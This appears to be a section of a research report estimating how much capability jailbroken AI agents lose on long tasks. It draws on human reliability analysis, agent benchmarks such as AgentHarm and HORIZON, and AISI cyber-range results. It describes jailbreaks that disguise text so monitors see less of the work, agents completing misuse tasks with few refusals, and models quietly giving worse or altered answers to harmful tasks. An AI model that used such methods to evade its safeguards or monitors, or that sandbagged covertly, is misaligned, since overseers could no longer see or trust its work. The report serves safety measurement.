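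Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports a much higher recovery rate: in successful runs, agents recovered from 95% of their errors. Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI training data, counted about 2.1 errors per successful run and 2.7 per failed one, and concluded that recovery separates success from failure more than avoiding errors does. That may be true, but the 95% is high partly because it covers only successful runs. A run with an unrepaired fatal error can't succeed, so the figure leaves out most of the failed repairs.

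*When to Intervene?* avoids this problem by including both kinds of run. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. Partial repair was no better than no repair, as one would expect if one remaining error often ruins a task. But the 21% also means that some unrepaired errors were harmless, and 40% of the runs in which agents repaired every error the annotators found still failed.

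These rates roughly show where real agents fall between the two extremes. If an agent eventually repairs a share *g* of its errors and the rest are fatal, its effective step success rate is p + (1 − p)g. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate of 66%, the jailbreak in the ten-step example would lower success from 71% to 51%, a relative loss of just over a quarter, compared with two thirds for an agent that repairs nothing. This estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic, since not every unrepaired error is fatal.

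It also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the repair rate, and none of these studies jailbroke its agents. If the repair rate also fell to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 46%, success would drop to 34%, and the loss would again exceed one half.

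## What methods for quantifying human error add

How well repairs protect a long task depends on how much a jailbreak raises the error rate at each step, and on how likely a second try is to fail once the first has failed. Engineers have had to estimate the same two things for people since the 1960s. Their estimates rest partly on data and partly on judgement, but some of the reasoning also applies to AI agents.

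### Why nuclear engineers put numbers on human error

To estimate how likely a nuclear plant is to have an accident, engineers lay out the possible sequences of events and give each event a probability of going wrong. For a pump, they can usually calculate that probability from engineering knowledge. But many sequences also depend on an operator noticing an alarm or opening a valve, and leaving people out would mean assuming they never make mistakes. Engineers therefore use human reliability analysis to find the human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person gets a given action wrong.

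*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to the assembly of American nuclear weapons. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962. He had adapted it to power plants by 1975, and the final handbook came out in 1983, four years after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Serious accidents are rare, so there is little data on how people behave in them, and analysts often rely on expert judgement. They typically give skilled actions an error probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

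Dozens of methods have followed. According to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering*, they tend to start from a nominal error probability, which is a default value for a type of task, and then adjust it. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as stress or poor instructions, that multiplies the error probability. Boring notes that the field generally attributes errors to the situation rather than to the person's shortcomings. It is therefore natural to treat a jailbreak as a performance shaping factor, because it changes the situation without changing the model.

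The methods don't settle how to count steps, though. Boring reports that there is no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, and that the number of performance shaping factors ranges from one to 50 across methods.

### Event trees and recovery in THERP

A THERP analyst lists the steps of a task and draws an event tree that splits into success and failure branches at each step. The analyst looks up a nominal error probability for each step, adjusts it for the conditions, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. If someone catches an error, a recovery branch leads back to the success path.

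*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the 1983 handbook, gives the example of a technician who tests a backup generator every week and has a 1% chance of forgetting to put it back online. An inspector checks right afterwards and misses the mistake 10% of the time, so one test in 1,000 leaves the generator offline. With no other checks, it stays offline until the next test, which makes it unavailable 0.1% of the time. Another check at the start of the fifth day, with a 5% chance of missing the problem, reduces this to 0.06%, because the mistake is usually fixed sooner even though it happens just as often.

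### Multiplying errors instead of subtracting accuracy

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, uses multiplication most directly. As Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe it, the method has nine types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with the task can make errors about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times, and boredom 1.4 times. The analyst judges how strongly a condition applies, as a proportion from 0 to 1, and calculates

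error probability = nominal value × ((multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1)

Each further condition multiplies the error probability by another factor of the same form. Time pressure at 40% of its full strength gives a factor of 5, which raises an error probability of 1% to 5%. But multiplying an error probability of 30% by 5 gives 150%, which is impossible.

SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP from 2005, has a formula that avoids this. Boring and Blackman describe a method with separate nominal error rates for thinking and acting and eight performance shaping factors. The nominal rates are 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action, and extreme stress has a multiplier of 5. When three or more factors are unfavourable, the analyst multiplies them all together to get a combined factor *F*, and adjusts the nominal error probability *N* to

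N′ = N × F ÷ (N × (F − 1) + 1)

The result can't exceed 1. The formula is the same as multiplying the odds of an error (the chance of error divided by the chance of success) by *F*. The table shows how a factor of 5 changes different error rates.

| Normal error rate | With a factor of 5 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 points |
| 10% | 36% | 26 points |
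| 30% | 68% | 38 points |

If a jailbreak works like this, it could cause a large loss on hard exam questions but only a small one on routine steps. The average jailbreak raised Haiku 4.5's error rate on graduate-level science questions from 35% to 61%, which multiplies the odds of an error by 2.8. The same factor would raise a 1% error rate on a routine step to 2.8% and shorten the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 24. If the jailbreak instead lowered accuracy on routine steps by the same 26 percentage points, the horizon would be about two steps.

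The published jailbreak scores don't show which rule is right. Across the five benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used, the average jailbreak multiplied Haiku's odds of an error by 1.9 to 3.8 and lowered its score by 15 to 27 points, so neither the multiplier nor the point loss was constant. The two rules give very different predictions only for easy steps, and these benchmarks contain hard questions.

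Even THERP doesn't always multiply the nominal error probability. For diagnosis under extreme stress, its final tables replace it with a flat 25% for experienced staff. A multiplier would similarly be a poor fit for a jailbreak that added about as many errors to easy steps as to hard ones.

The evidence for the human multipliers is also weaker than it looks. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, but in some cases only because they found no new evidence against them. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added distraction as a condition, which makes errors two to four times as likely, though they said they would have expected a much larger effect. Agreement between methods adds little support, because SPAR-H took many of its multipliers from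 THERP and filled gaps with expert judgement.

### When one failure makes the next likelier

THERP also has rules for dependence, which means that success or failure at one action changes the probability of success at another. Swain and Guttmann use five levels. With zero dependence, an error doesn't affect the next action, and with complete dependence the next action is certain to fail too. For the levels in between, an action with an ordinary error probability of *N* has the following error probability after a failure:

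| Dependence | Formula | Result for N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.51 |

Even low dependence makes the second error six times as likely as usual, and high dependence makes it about 50 times as likely. Swain and Guttmann chose these levels because they gave believable answers for power plants, not because experiments supported them. Dividing the range into quarters had made the jump from zero to low dependence too big, and a logarithmic scale had made double failures look implausibly rare. They acknowledged that much of the handbook rested on their own judgement.

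Their example of someone checking a tax return shows how to choose a level of dependence. A person who re-adds a column of figures in the same order is likely to repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up reduces it to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. By the next day the person will have forgotten the sums, so a new attempt at the arithmetic is practically independent. However, they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction again.

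When an AI agent retries a step, its errors may also be random or persistent. High dependence between tries would make the retries discussed in the previous section much less effective. In the ten-step example with two tries per step, independent tries gave a 90% chance of finishing in normal use and 69% after the jailbreak. If the second try depends highly on the first, those chances fall to 57% and 30%. The jailbreak then eliminates almost half of the successes, rather than about a quarter.

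An early mistake can also spoil several later steps. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and has a 1% chance of setting that equipment up wrongly. If each instrument instead had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong once in a million jobs. But a faulty set-up gives all three the same error. The technician is most likely to catch it when instrument after instrument seems to need adjusting.

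Swain and Guttmann estimate that after a small set-up error, the technician has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious at the second instrument. After a large error, the chance is 90% at the first instrument and, if the technician suspects nothing there, 99% at the second. Small errors therefore go unnoticed 10% of the time and large ones 0.1% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, all three instruments end up wrong in about one job in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as if the errors were independent. These estimates are also judgements, but they support the earlier point that a plausible wrong answer can do more harm than an obvious failure.

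### A five-step office task

Suppose a clerk pays an invoice in five steps: matching it to an order, copying the amount, choosing the account to charge, working out the tax, and scheduling the payment. The clerk gets each step wrong 1% of the time. A checker reviews every step, normally misses 10% of errors, and corrects the rest. Any error that remains spoils the payment.

The event tree splits at each step. In 99% of cases the clerk's work is right. In the other 1%, the tree splits again on whether an independent checker catches the error. The checker catches nine errors in ten, which returns the work to the success path. The chance that the work is right after one step is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 99.9%, and after five steps it is 99.5%.

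A checker who is highly dependent on the clerk misses 55% of the clerk's errors instead of 10%. The formula is (1 + N) ÷ 2, where N is the 10% miss rate without dependence. A checker might become this dependent after seeing the clerk's reasoning and finding it convincing. The next table gives the chance of a correct payment with and without a factor of 5, applied with the SPAR-H formula.

| Checker | No factor | Factor on the clerk only | Factor on both |
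|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 78.2% | – |
| Independent | 99.5% | 97.6% | 91.7% |
| Highly dependent | 97.3% | 87.5% | 84.7% |

An independent checker who is free of the bad condition prevents almost nine-tenths of the failures that the affected clerk would otherwise cause, while a highly dependent checker under the same condition prevents only three-tenths. For an AI agent, an automatic test of the finished work is closer to the independent checker, and asking the jailbroken model to check its own answer is closer to the dependent one.

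One difficult step can cause most of the drop in success. If the clerk normally chose the wrong account 30% of the time, the factor would lower the chance of success without a checker from 67% to 26%, mostly because the clerk would choose the wrong account more often.

The table assumes that the clerk's errors at different steps are independent. Dependence between steps makes the clerk more likely to get all of them right, as with the clustered failures discussed earlier. Swain and Guttmann's rule for high dependence raises the success rate after a success from *p* to (1 + *p*) ÷ 2. Without a checker, the clerk would then pay the invoice correctly 97% of the time in normal conditions and 86% with the factor, compared with 95% and 78% in the table. However, dependence makes a check or a retry less useful, because either one helps only if it succeeds where the original attempt failed.

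### How well the methods predict

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results of the main test of these methods, the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how licensed crews would handle emergencies in a control-room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The crews had to carry out nine actions after a steam generator tube ruptured and four after the steam generators lost their water supply. Independent experts then compared the predictions with what the crews did. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that earlier benchmarks had mainly compared methods with each other. Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is accurate, because both can be wrong.

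No method was clearly the best, and estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Some of that variation comes from the analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up study at an American plant simulator in which several teams used each method, and teams with the same method still reached different results. Bell and Williams are more positive about HEART, which Williams invented, and cite validation studies in which its estimates broadly matched known data.

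Simulator studies also can't test small probabilities. Fourteen crews took part in the Halden experiments. Even if none of them failed an action, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level, so the result wouldn't show whether an estimate of 1 in 1,000 was right. The study was better suited to testing whether analysts could tell which actions were hardest and why crews had trouble with them. Dang, Massaiu and colleagues therefore describe an assessment that was both qualitative and quantitative in *Quantitative results of the HRA empirical study*.

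Multipliers borrowed from methods for quantifying human error are therefore too imprecise to be useful for jailbreaks. Over a long task, it matters a great deal whether a jailbreak doubles the odds of an error or multiplies them by five, but trained analysts often disagree by more than that difference about people they know well.

### Applications to AI agents

Most recent work that combines these methods with AI uses language models to study or support human operators. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers models as assistants to analysts and warns that they may produce plausible numbers that nobody has reviewed. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong et al., 2026) uses several models to simulate a control-room team, because THERP and SPAR-H largely miss how team members interact.

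*NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes an AI agent that helps nuclear operators follow procedures. Safety gates restrict what the agent may recommend, and their thresholds adjust continuously based on performance shaping factors. These factors, such as workload and time pressure, still describe the human operator rather than the agent.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) comes closest to treating the agent as the fallible worker. It adapts methods for investigating human accidents, and traces incidents to the agent's training and design, to outside conditions, and to errors in the agent's own processing. A jailbreak would presumably count as an outside condition. The framework explains incidents after they happen and doesn't estimate probabilities. Nobody seems to have taken an agent's normal error rate, multiplied it by a factor for a jailbreak, and checked the prediction against actual runs.

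### Where the analogy fails

Swain and Guttmann consider complete dependence unusual between two workers and more common between two actions by the same person. Two copies of a model share all their weaknesses, which two people rarely do, so a second copy that receives the same input is more like the same person trying again. The repeated errors in the voting experiments fit this comparison.

The Gradient Institute lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways that multi-agent systems can fail, and *Position* (2025), a paper on scaling up such systems, describes developing agents with decorrelated errors as an open problem. Someone who applied THERP's values for humans to a jailbroken agent and a checker based on the same model could therefore greatly overestimate how many errors the checker would catch.

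THERP also assumes that plant staff mean well, so it doesn't cover the deliberately poor answers that a model may give to harmful requests. The capability lost to such answers at each step could depend more on how harmful the step looks than on how difficult it is.

Researchers can measure an agent's error rate directly by running it through the same step hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Analysts can't do this with a human operator in an emergency, so they estimate human error from tables. About 300 attempts at a step with the jailbreak and 300 without it would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise in the error rate from 1% to 4.8%. Researchers can also measure dependence by counting how often a second attempt fails after the first has failed. Analysts using the NRC's newer method already consider how a first failure changes the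 context for later actions, and for an agent, much of that context is in the record of the run.

Researchers could test whether a jailbreak multiplies errors or adds them using only harmless steps. They would apply the same jailbreak to routine and difficult steps and check whether the odds of an error rise by the same factor on both.

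## Loss measured on agents whose safeguards were bypassed

How much a long task magnifies a capability loss depends on what a jailbreak does to an agent at each step, and hardly anyone has measured that. The most direct test is a preliminary experiment in an appendix to the paper by Zhu and colleagues. The jailbroken agents lost far more capability than the same model did on single questions, but it isn't clear that small losses multiplying caused the difference.

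### The agent experiment

The researchers used a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals, so its losses under jailbreaks were mostly losses of skill. It worked on 30 open-ended biology research tasks by calling tools, handing parts of the work to subagents and writing a final answer. Without a jailbreak, its average score was 58.6%. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, which left about 35%. Zhu and colleagues found that the same model lost 8% to 15% on single questions.

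The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and all but the smallest were above 10%. The paper gives exact figures for three jailbreaks (1.7%, 60.7% and 75.6%), so the other six must have averaged 37%. One or two extreme cases therefore don't explain the high average. The figures for single jailbreaks are rough, though, because with 30 tasks the standard error of a score can be as large as 9 points, and a 10% loss here is only 6 points.

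### Whether the losses multiplied

If every step had to succeed and each lost 8% to 15%, it would take only three to six steps to reach a total loss of 40%. A research task with searches, delegated work and a write-up probably takes many more. The agent kept 60% of its normal score, whereas the same losses over 30 steps would have left it with at most 8%.

The results therefore don't fit a model in which the loss simply multiplies at every tool call. Perhaps only a few steps in each task were as hard as an exam question, or the agent fixed most of the extra errors. The loss may also not have compounded at all, and the agent may sometimes have made a single mistake that ruined the whole task.

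Zhu and colleagues give an example of the last kind. The strongest attack in the study lowered the model's score on single questions by only about 2% but hurt the agent's performance much more. They think the attack's text displaced the task instructions rather than weakening the model, and that an attacker would probably fix this.

They also warn that the agents only partly complied with the jailbreaks. Five of the nine jailbreaks disguise text, and the researchers told the agent to keep its work disguised throughout. It did so in an average of 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the jailbreak, so a monitor reading the whole run would have seen much of the work in plain text. Full compliance might have caused a larger capability loss. But the researchers adapted the jailbreaks to agents in only one simple way, and a better adaptation might reduce the loss.

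The effort of working with disguised text can't explain all of the loss, because the largest loss came from a jailbreak that doesn't disguise text. Some of the loss may also have arisen when agents wrote their final answers. The researchers decoded disguised answers before grading them, so an agent that did the research well but garbled its answer could have lost marks.

Part of the gap in capability loss between agents and single questions may come from the choice of jailbreaks, since the average for agents covers nine and the one for questions seems to cover all 28. The comparison is also uncertain because a task score isn't necessarily a success rate. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, agents completed almost none of the longest workflows but still earned high partial scores. If the biology tasks also gave partial credit, the loss in fully completed tasks could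 have been larger than 40%.

### A loss paid once or at every step

A jailbroken agent may lose capability only once if safeguards check just the opening request, but it may lose some at every step if they monitor the whole run. The experiment used tasks of one general kind and didn't vary their length, so either pattern could have produced the 40%. The two patterns would produce very different results at other lengths. The table assumes that every step must succeed and that all steps are alike.

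| Task length, compared with the tasks tested | Loss if paid once | Loss if paid at every step |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 40% | 12% |
| Half | 40% | 23% |
| The same | 40% | 40% |
| Double | 40% | 64% |
| Four times | 40% | 87% |

A one-time loss can shorten an agent's time horizon more than a recurring one. If it makes 40% of runs fail at the start, the agent can't succeed more than 60% of the time on any task, however short. The agent then has no 80% time horizon, and with a constant hazard its 50% horizon falls to about a quarter of normal. A recurring loss of the size in the table would only halve both horizons, if we treat the baseline score of 58.6% as a success rate. The recurring loss lowers success more than the one-time loss on tasks longer than those tested, and less on shorter ones. We therefore couldn't tell from a single horizon figure which kind of loss a jailbroken agent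 had.

The two kinds can also mix. A jailbreak entered once usually stays in the text that the model processes at each step, so it may continue to distract the model after it has bypassed the safeguards.

### Short tasks with tools

An earlier result suggested that jailbroken agents lose almost no capability. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks (440 with variants), each with a harmless counterpart. The tools are simulated, and a typical task needs three or four of them. *AgentHarm* tested one jailbreak template on a range of models and compared scores on the harmful and harmless tasks, counting only those the agents didn't refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, a loss of 6%.

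These tasks are too short to show whether a loss compounds. If GPT-4o's 6% loss came from equal losses at each of about 3.5 tool calls, it lost just under 2% per call, which would compound to 45% over 32 calls. If it came from a single misunderstanding at the start, the loss over 32 calls would still be 6%. The agents could also correct mistakes such as naming a file that doesn't exist, because most of the tools return an error message when the agent makes one.

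In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how agents handle the easiest AgentHarm tasks when given a lot of irrelevant text, without a jailbreak. With 200,000 tokens of random text added, GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero, while DeepSeek-V3.1's fell by only about 10 points. This supports the idea that text added once can keep hurting an agent's performance, though at extreme lengths. The median jailbreak in the Claude study added fewer than 5,000 tokens. A long agent run can produce far more text than that, and nobody seems to have tested whether a jailbreak makes that text harder for the agent to handle.

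Some misuse may not need a jailbreak, and so would avoid the capability loss that jailbreaks can cause. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. When the models had tools and an instruction to act, their refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower than when they answered in text. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, four of five agents completed at least 78% of the misuse tasks tested on real devices and almost never refused.

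### Lost skill or refusal

A jailbroken agent may score badly because it has become worse at the task or because it still refuses some of the work. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, reran AgentHarm on eight newer models with a jailbreak template much like the original. The next table shows four of them. Its last column divides the jailbroken score by the share of runs without a refusal. This gives the highest average score that the runs without a refusal could have had, since an agent that refuses partway through can still earn some credit.

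| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Score when jailbroken | Jailbroken runs with a refusal | Highest possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 78% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 56% | 27% | 76% |
| GPT 5.2 | 62% | 24% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 23% | 45% | 41% |

Refusals could explain nearly all of Gemini 3 Flash's loss, but not Gemini 3 Pro's. Even when Gemini 3 Pro didn't refuse, it scored at most half as well as it did on harmless tasks. The jailbreak lowered its refusal rate from 62% to 45%, but its average score on harmful tasks didn't rise.

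The measured loss could reflect lost skill or reluctance that the automatic judge didn't count as refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o quietly change some tasks, for example by writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it. An agent that does this gets a low score even if it is just as able.

DeepSeek 3.2 scored about 7 points higher on the harmful tasks than on the harmless ones. This is probably because the two sets of tasks aren't equally hard, or because the template's demand for direct compliance made the agent more likely to follow through. The jailbreak presumably didn't make it more skilled. A gap of a few points on AgentHarm, including GPT-4o's in 2024, is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak tax.

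Refusals can also compound. A 2% chance of refusing at each step would stop about half of all 32-step runs, even if the agent had lost no skill. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had already used at least one tool, and that this share grew as they added text, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An evaluation that checks for refusals only at the start would miss these later refusals.

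### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers would need to run the same kinds of task at several lengths, with and without a jailbreak, and score every step. According to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), most agent benchmarks report one overall success rate and rarely show how it changes with task length. But tasks can be lengthened in a controlled way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a framework that does this in several domains and traces where agents fail.

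The tasks should be harmless, and the normal agent should finish even the longest ones most of the time, because a drop in success is hard to measure if the success rate is already low. Using a model without refusals, as Zhu and colleagues did, would isolate the loss of skill. A second set of runs with the released model would show how much refusals add to that loss.

If the jailbroken agent keeps the same share of its normal success rate at every task length, the loss occurs once per task. If that share shrinks steadily as tasks get longer, the loss recurs during the task. If the agent repairs the added errors, its success rate should barely change, but it should take more steps.

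This study needn't be large. Suppose a jailbroken agent finishes 60% of tasks at one length, and the normal agent finishes nearly all of them. If the loss recurs, the jailbroken agent would finish 36% of tasks at double the length. About 70 independent runs at each length would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

Scoring each step would show why success fell. The researchers would record whether the agent got the step right, whether it noticed any mistake and whether it repaired it. Repeating some steps many times from the same saved point would separate random errors from persistent failures. The formulas for retries and missed errors use these measurements, which no one has published for a jailbroken agent.

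In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) saved agents partway through office-type tasks and resumed each one from the same point, with either the jailbreak text still present or harmless text of similar length in its place. They were studying how agents respond to safety reminders, but the same design could test whether a loss of skill lasts after the jailbreak text is removed. If an agent recovers without the text, the text was hurting it at every step, but if it does equally badly either way, the damage happened earlier.

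Wang and colleagues also sorted the results into five outcomes: an unauthorised action, a completed task, an explicit refusal, a technical failure, and a task left unfinished for no stated reason. On harmless tasks with a neutral reminder, Qwen3.6-27B completed 463 of 768 runs, explicitly refused 4, and left 297 unfinished for no stated reason. These totals combine runs with and without the jailbreak text, so they don't measure a jailbreak tax. They suggest that counting refusals and treating every other failure as lost skill would leave a lot unexplained, and that researchers would have to look at the agent's steps to find out why it stopped.

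## What long agent benchmarks and simulated cyber-attacks show

Nobody has published runs of a jailbroken agent on tasks of several lengths, but researchers have tested ordinary agents on many long tasks. The results from these tests show whether the chance of finishing a task falls with its length as the step models predict, and give some idea of how much capability an agent could lose and still finish.

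### Where long tasks break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled amounts. It measures a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need, so retries don't count. Buying wireless headphones under a price limit has a length of eight, even if an agent makes forty wrong clicks on the way.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. One was to insert extra steps the agent can't skip, which suits operating-system and database work. The other was to join several independent tasks into one, which suits web and simulated robot tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025.

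Joined tasks directly test the product rule. An agent that completes each of two tasks 80% of the time should complete both 64% of the time. If it does worse, handling two goals at once must cause extra errors, such as knocking over a finished stack of blocks while building the next one. If it does better, it probably tends to fail both tasks in the same runs.

Performance fell with length in all four kinds of work, but not at the same lengths. Web agents could handle numbers of steps at which robot agents failed. In the paper's example, a robot agent reliably moves a single block but fails completely when the task takes three steps in a row. Something else must go wrong when the moves are combined, because the paper's explanation for such collapses, that small errors compound, is not enough to account for this one. An agent that gets 90% of single moves right should finish three of them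 73% of the time. For success to drop to 5%, it would have to get only 37% of single moves right.

The researchers had an AI judge sort failed runs into seven overlapping categories. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint the user gave at the start, came to dominate. On a sample of 40 runs, the judge agreed closely with expert labels (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The experts agreed less with each other (0.61), so even people find it hard to draw clear lines between the categories.

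An agent is unlikely to forget an instruction it has just read, so the part of the hazard that comes from forgetting must start near zero and rise. The product rule doesn't account for these errors, and single-step tests don't detect them because they appear only later in a task.

Some of HORIZON's examples also show why repair fails, and why more retries would not have helped. One agent didn't notice that the system had refused a command, and carried on as if it had worked. Another kept assuming that every database table had a certain column. A third deleted a backup before it had finished copying the data, so it had nothing left to restore.

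The researchers conclude that better models alone won't be enough, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. That may have been true of the models they tested, but the cyber results below suggest that they underestimated what newer models could do.

### Work that is hard to check

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

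Scoring an argument is a short task, so length doesn't explain the models' failures there. Retrying wouldn't have helped much, because a model that can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones also can't pick out its best attempt. In the retry formulas, both the step success rate and the share of errors caught are low.

Developers have improved models fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. Models' ability to repair mistakes has presumably grown most in the same kinds of work. If so, that ability should help an agent more in a network intrusion, where the agent can usually tell quickly whether a step worked, than in a laboratory project, where a mistake may stay hidden for weeks.

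METR's published horizons are too imprecise to show the effect of a jailbreak by themselves. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. Zhao's estimates imply that doubling the hazard would shorten the best agents' horizons by a similar amount, a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Running the same tasks with and without a jailbreak would largely avoid this problem, because any error in the human times would affect both horizons alike.

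### Cyber time horizons

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates separate time horizons for hacking skills. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes narrow tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. AISI uses the 80% horizon. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

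In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

The test is now too easy for the newest of these models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI got these results with a simple harness, which is hard to reconcile with HORIZON's claim that stronger models alone won't be enough.

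Success rates this high leave no decline to fit a curve to, and AISI acknowledges that its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. Such high rates would also hide most of the effect of a jailbreak. If an agent's true success rate on a task were 99.5%, doubling the hazard would lower it to 99%, and no test of ordinary size would detect that difference.

### Ten runs on a 32-step network

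AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, involve longer tasks. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a corporate network used in the earlier calculations. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The network is small and undefended, and the agent begins with some access to it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the model finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares the two versions of Mythos.

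If all steps were equally risky and one failure ended the run, finishing 30% of runs would imply a step success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%. The average number of steps completed would then be

p × (1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

which comes to about 18. The model actually averaged 22. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the seven unfinished runs must have reached about step 18 on average, whereas the formula predicts 12.

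If the risk of failure came late in the task, runs would get further than expected before they failed. The next table keeps the success rate at 30% and varies where in the task the risk falls.

| Where the risk lies | Average steps completed |
|---|---|
| All in the first 16 steps | 14 |
| Spread evenly | 18 |
| All in the last 16 steps | 25 |
| Mythos Preview's actual runs | 22 |

The actual average lies between the last two cases, which is unsurprising because the later steps of this range are known to be harder. A fresh agent placed at step 25 might have had just as much trouble there, so the agent didn't necessarily get worse or lose track as the run went on.

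The gap could also be luck. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, seven failed runs would get as far as these did about one time in twenty. Fitting the same model differently also shrinks the gap. If each of the seven unfinished runs ended in one failed step, the agent failed 7 of about 227 attempted steps, a step success rate of 96.9%. At that rate, 37% of runs would finish and the average run would complete 20 steps, which is fairly close to what happened.

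Ten runs can show that a model is able to finish the task, but not how reliably. Three successes in ten are consistent with true success rates from 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval), and therefore with step success rates from 91.9% to 98.7%. If the improvement from 3 successes to 6 reflects the true success rates, the product rule implies that the hazard fell by a factor of 2.4. But two equally good versions, run ten times each, would differ by at least this much in one direction or the other about a quarter of the time. It would take about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60%.

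The later version's results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence that it improved. It finished 3 of 10 runs there, and no model had completed that range before.

### What a larger token budget buys

All of these calculations treat an unfinished run as one that went wrong, but the agent may have run out of tokens while still making progress. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. If the token limit cut off all seven of Mythos Preview's unfinished runs in this way, the 30% success rate would reflect that limit, and the runs would contain no fatal errors from which to estimate a hazard.

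AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent, and this kind of curve gives evidence about whether agents can recover from mistakes. If the first wrong step ruined every run, extra tokens would not help a run that had already gone wrong. When extra tokens do help, at least some of the runs that would otherwise have stopped were still recoverable.

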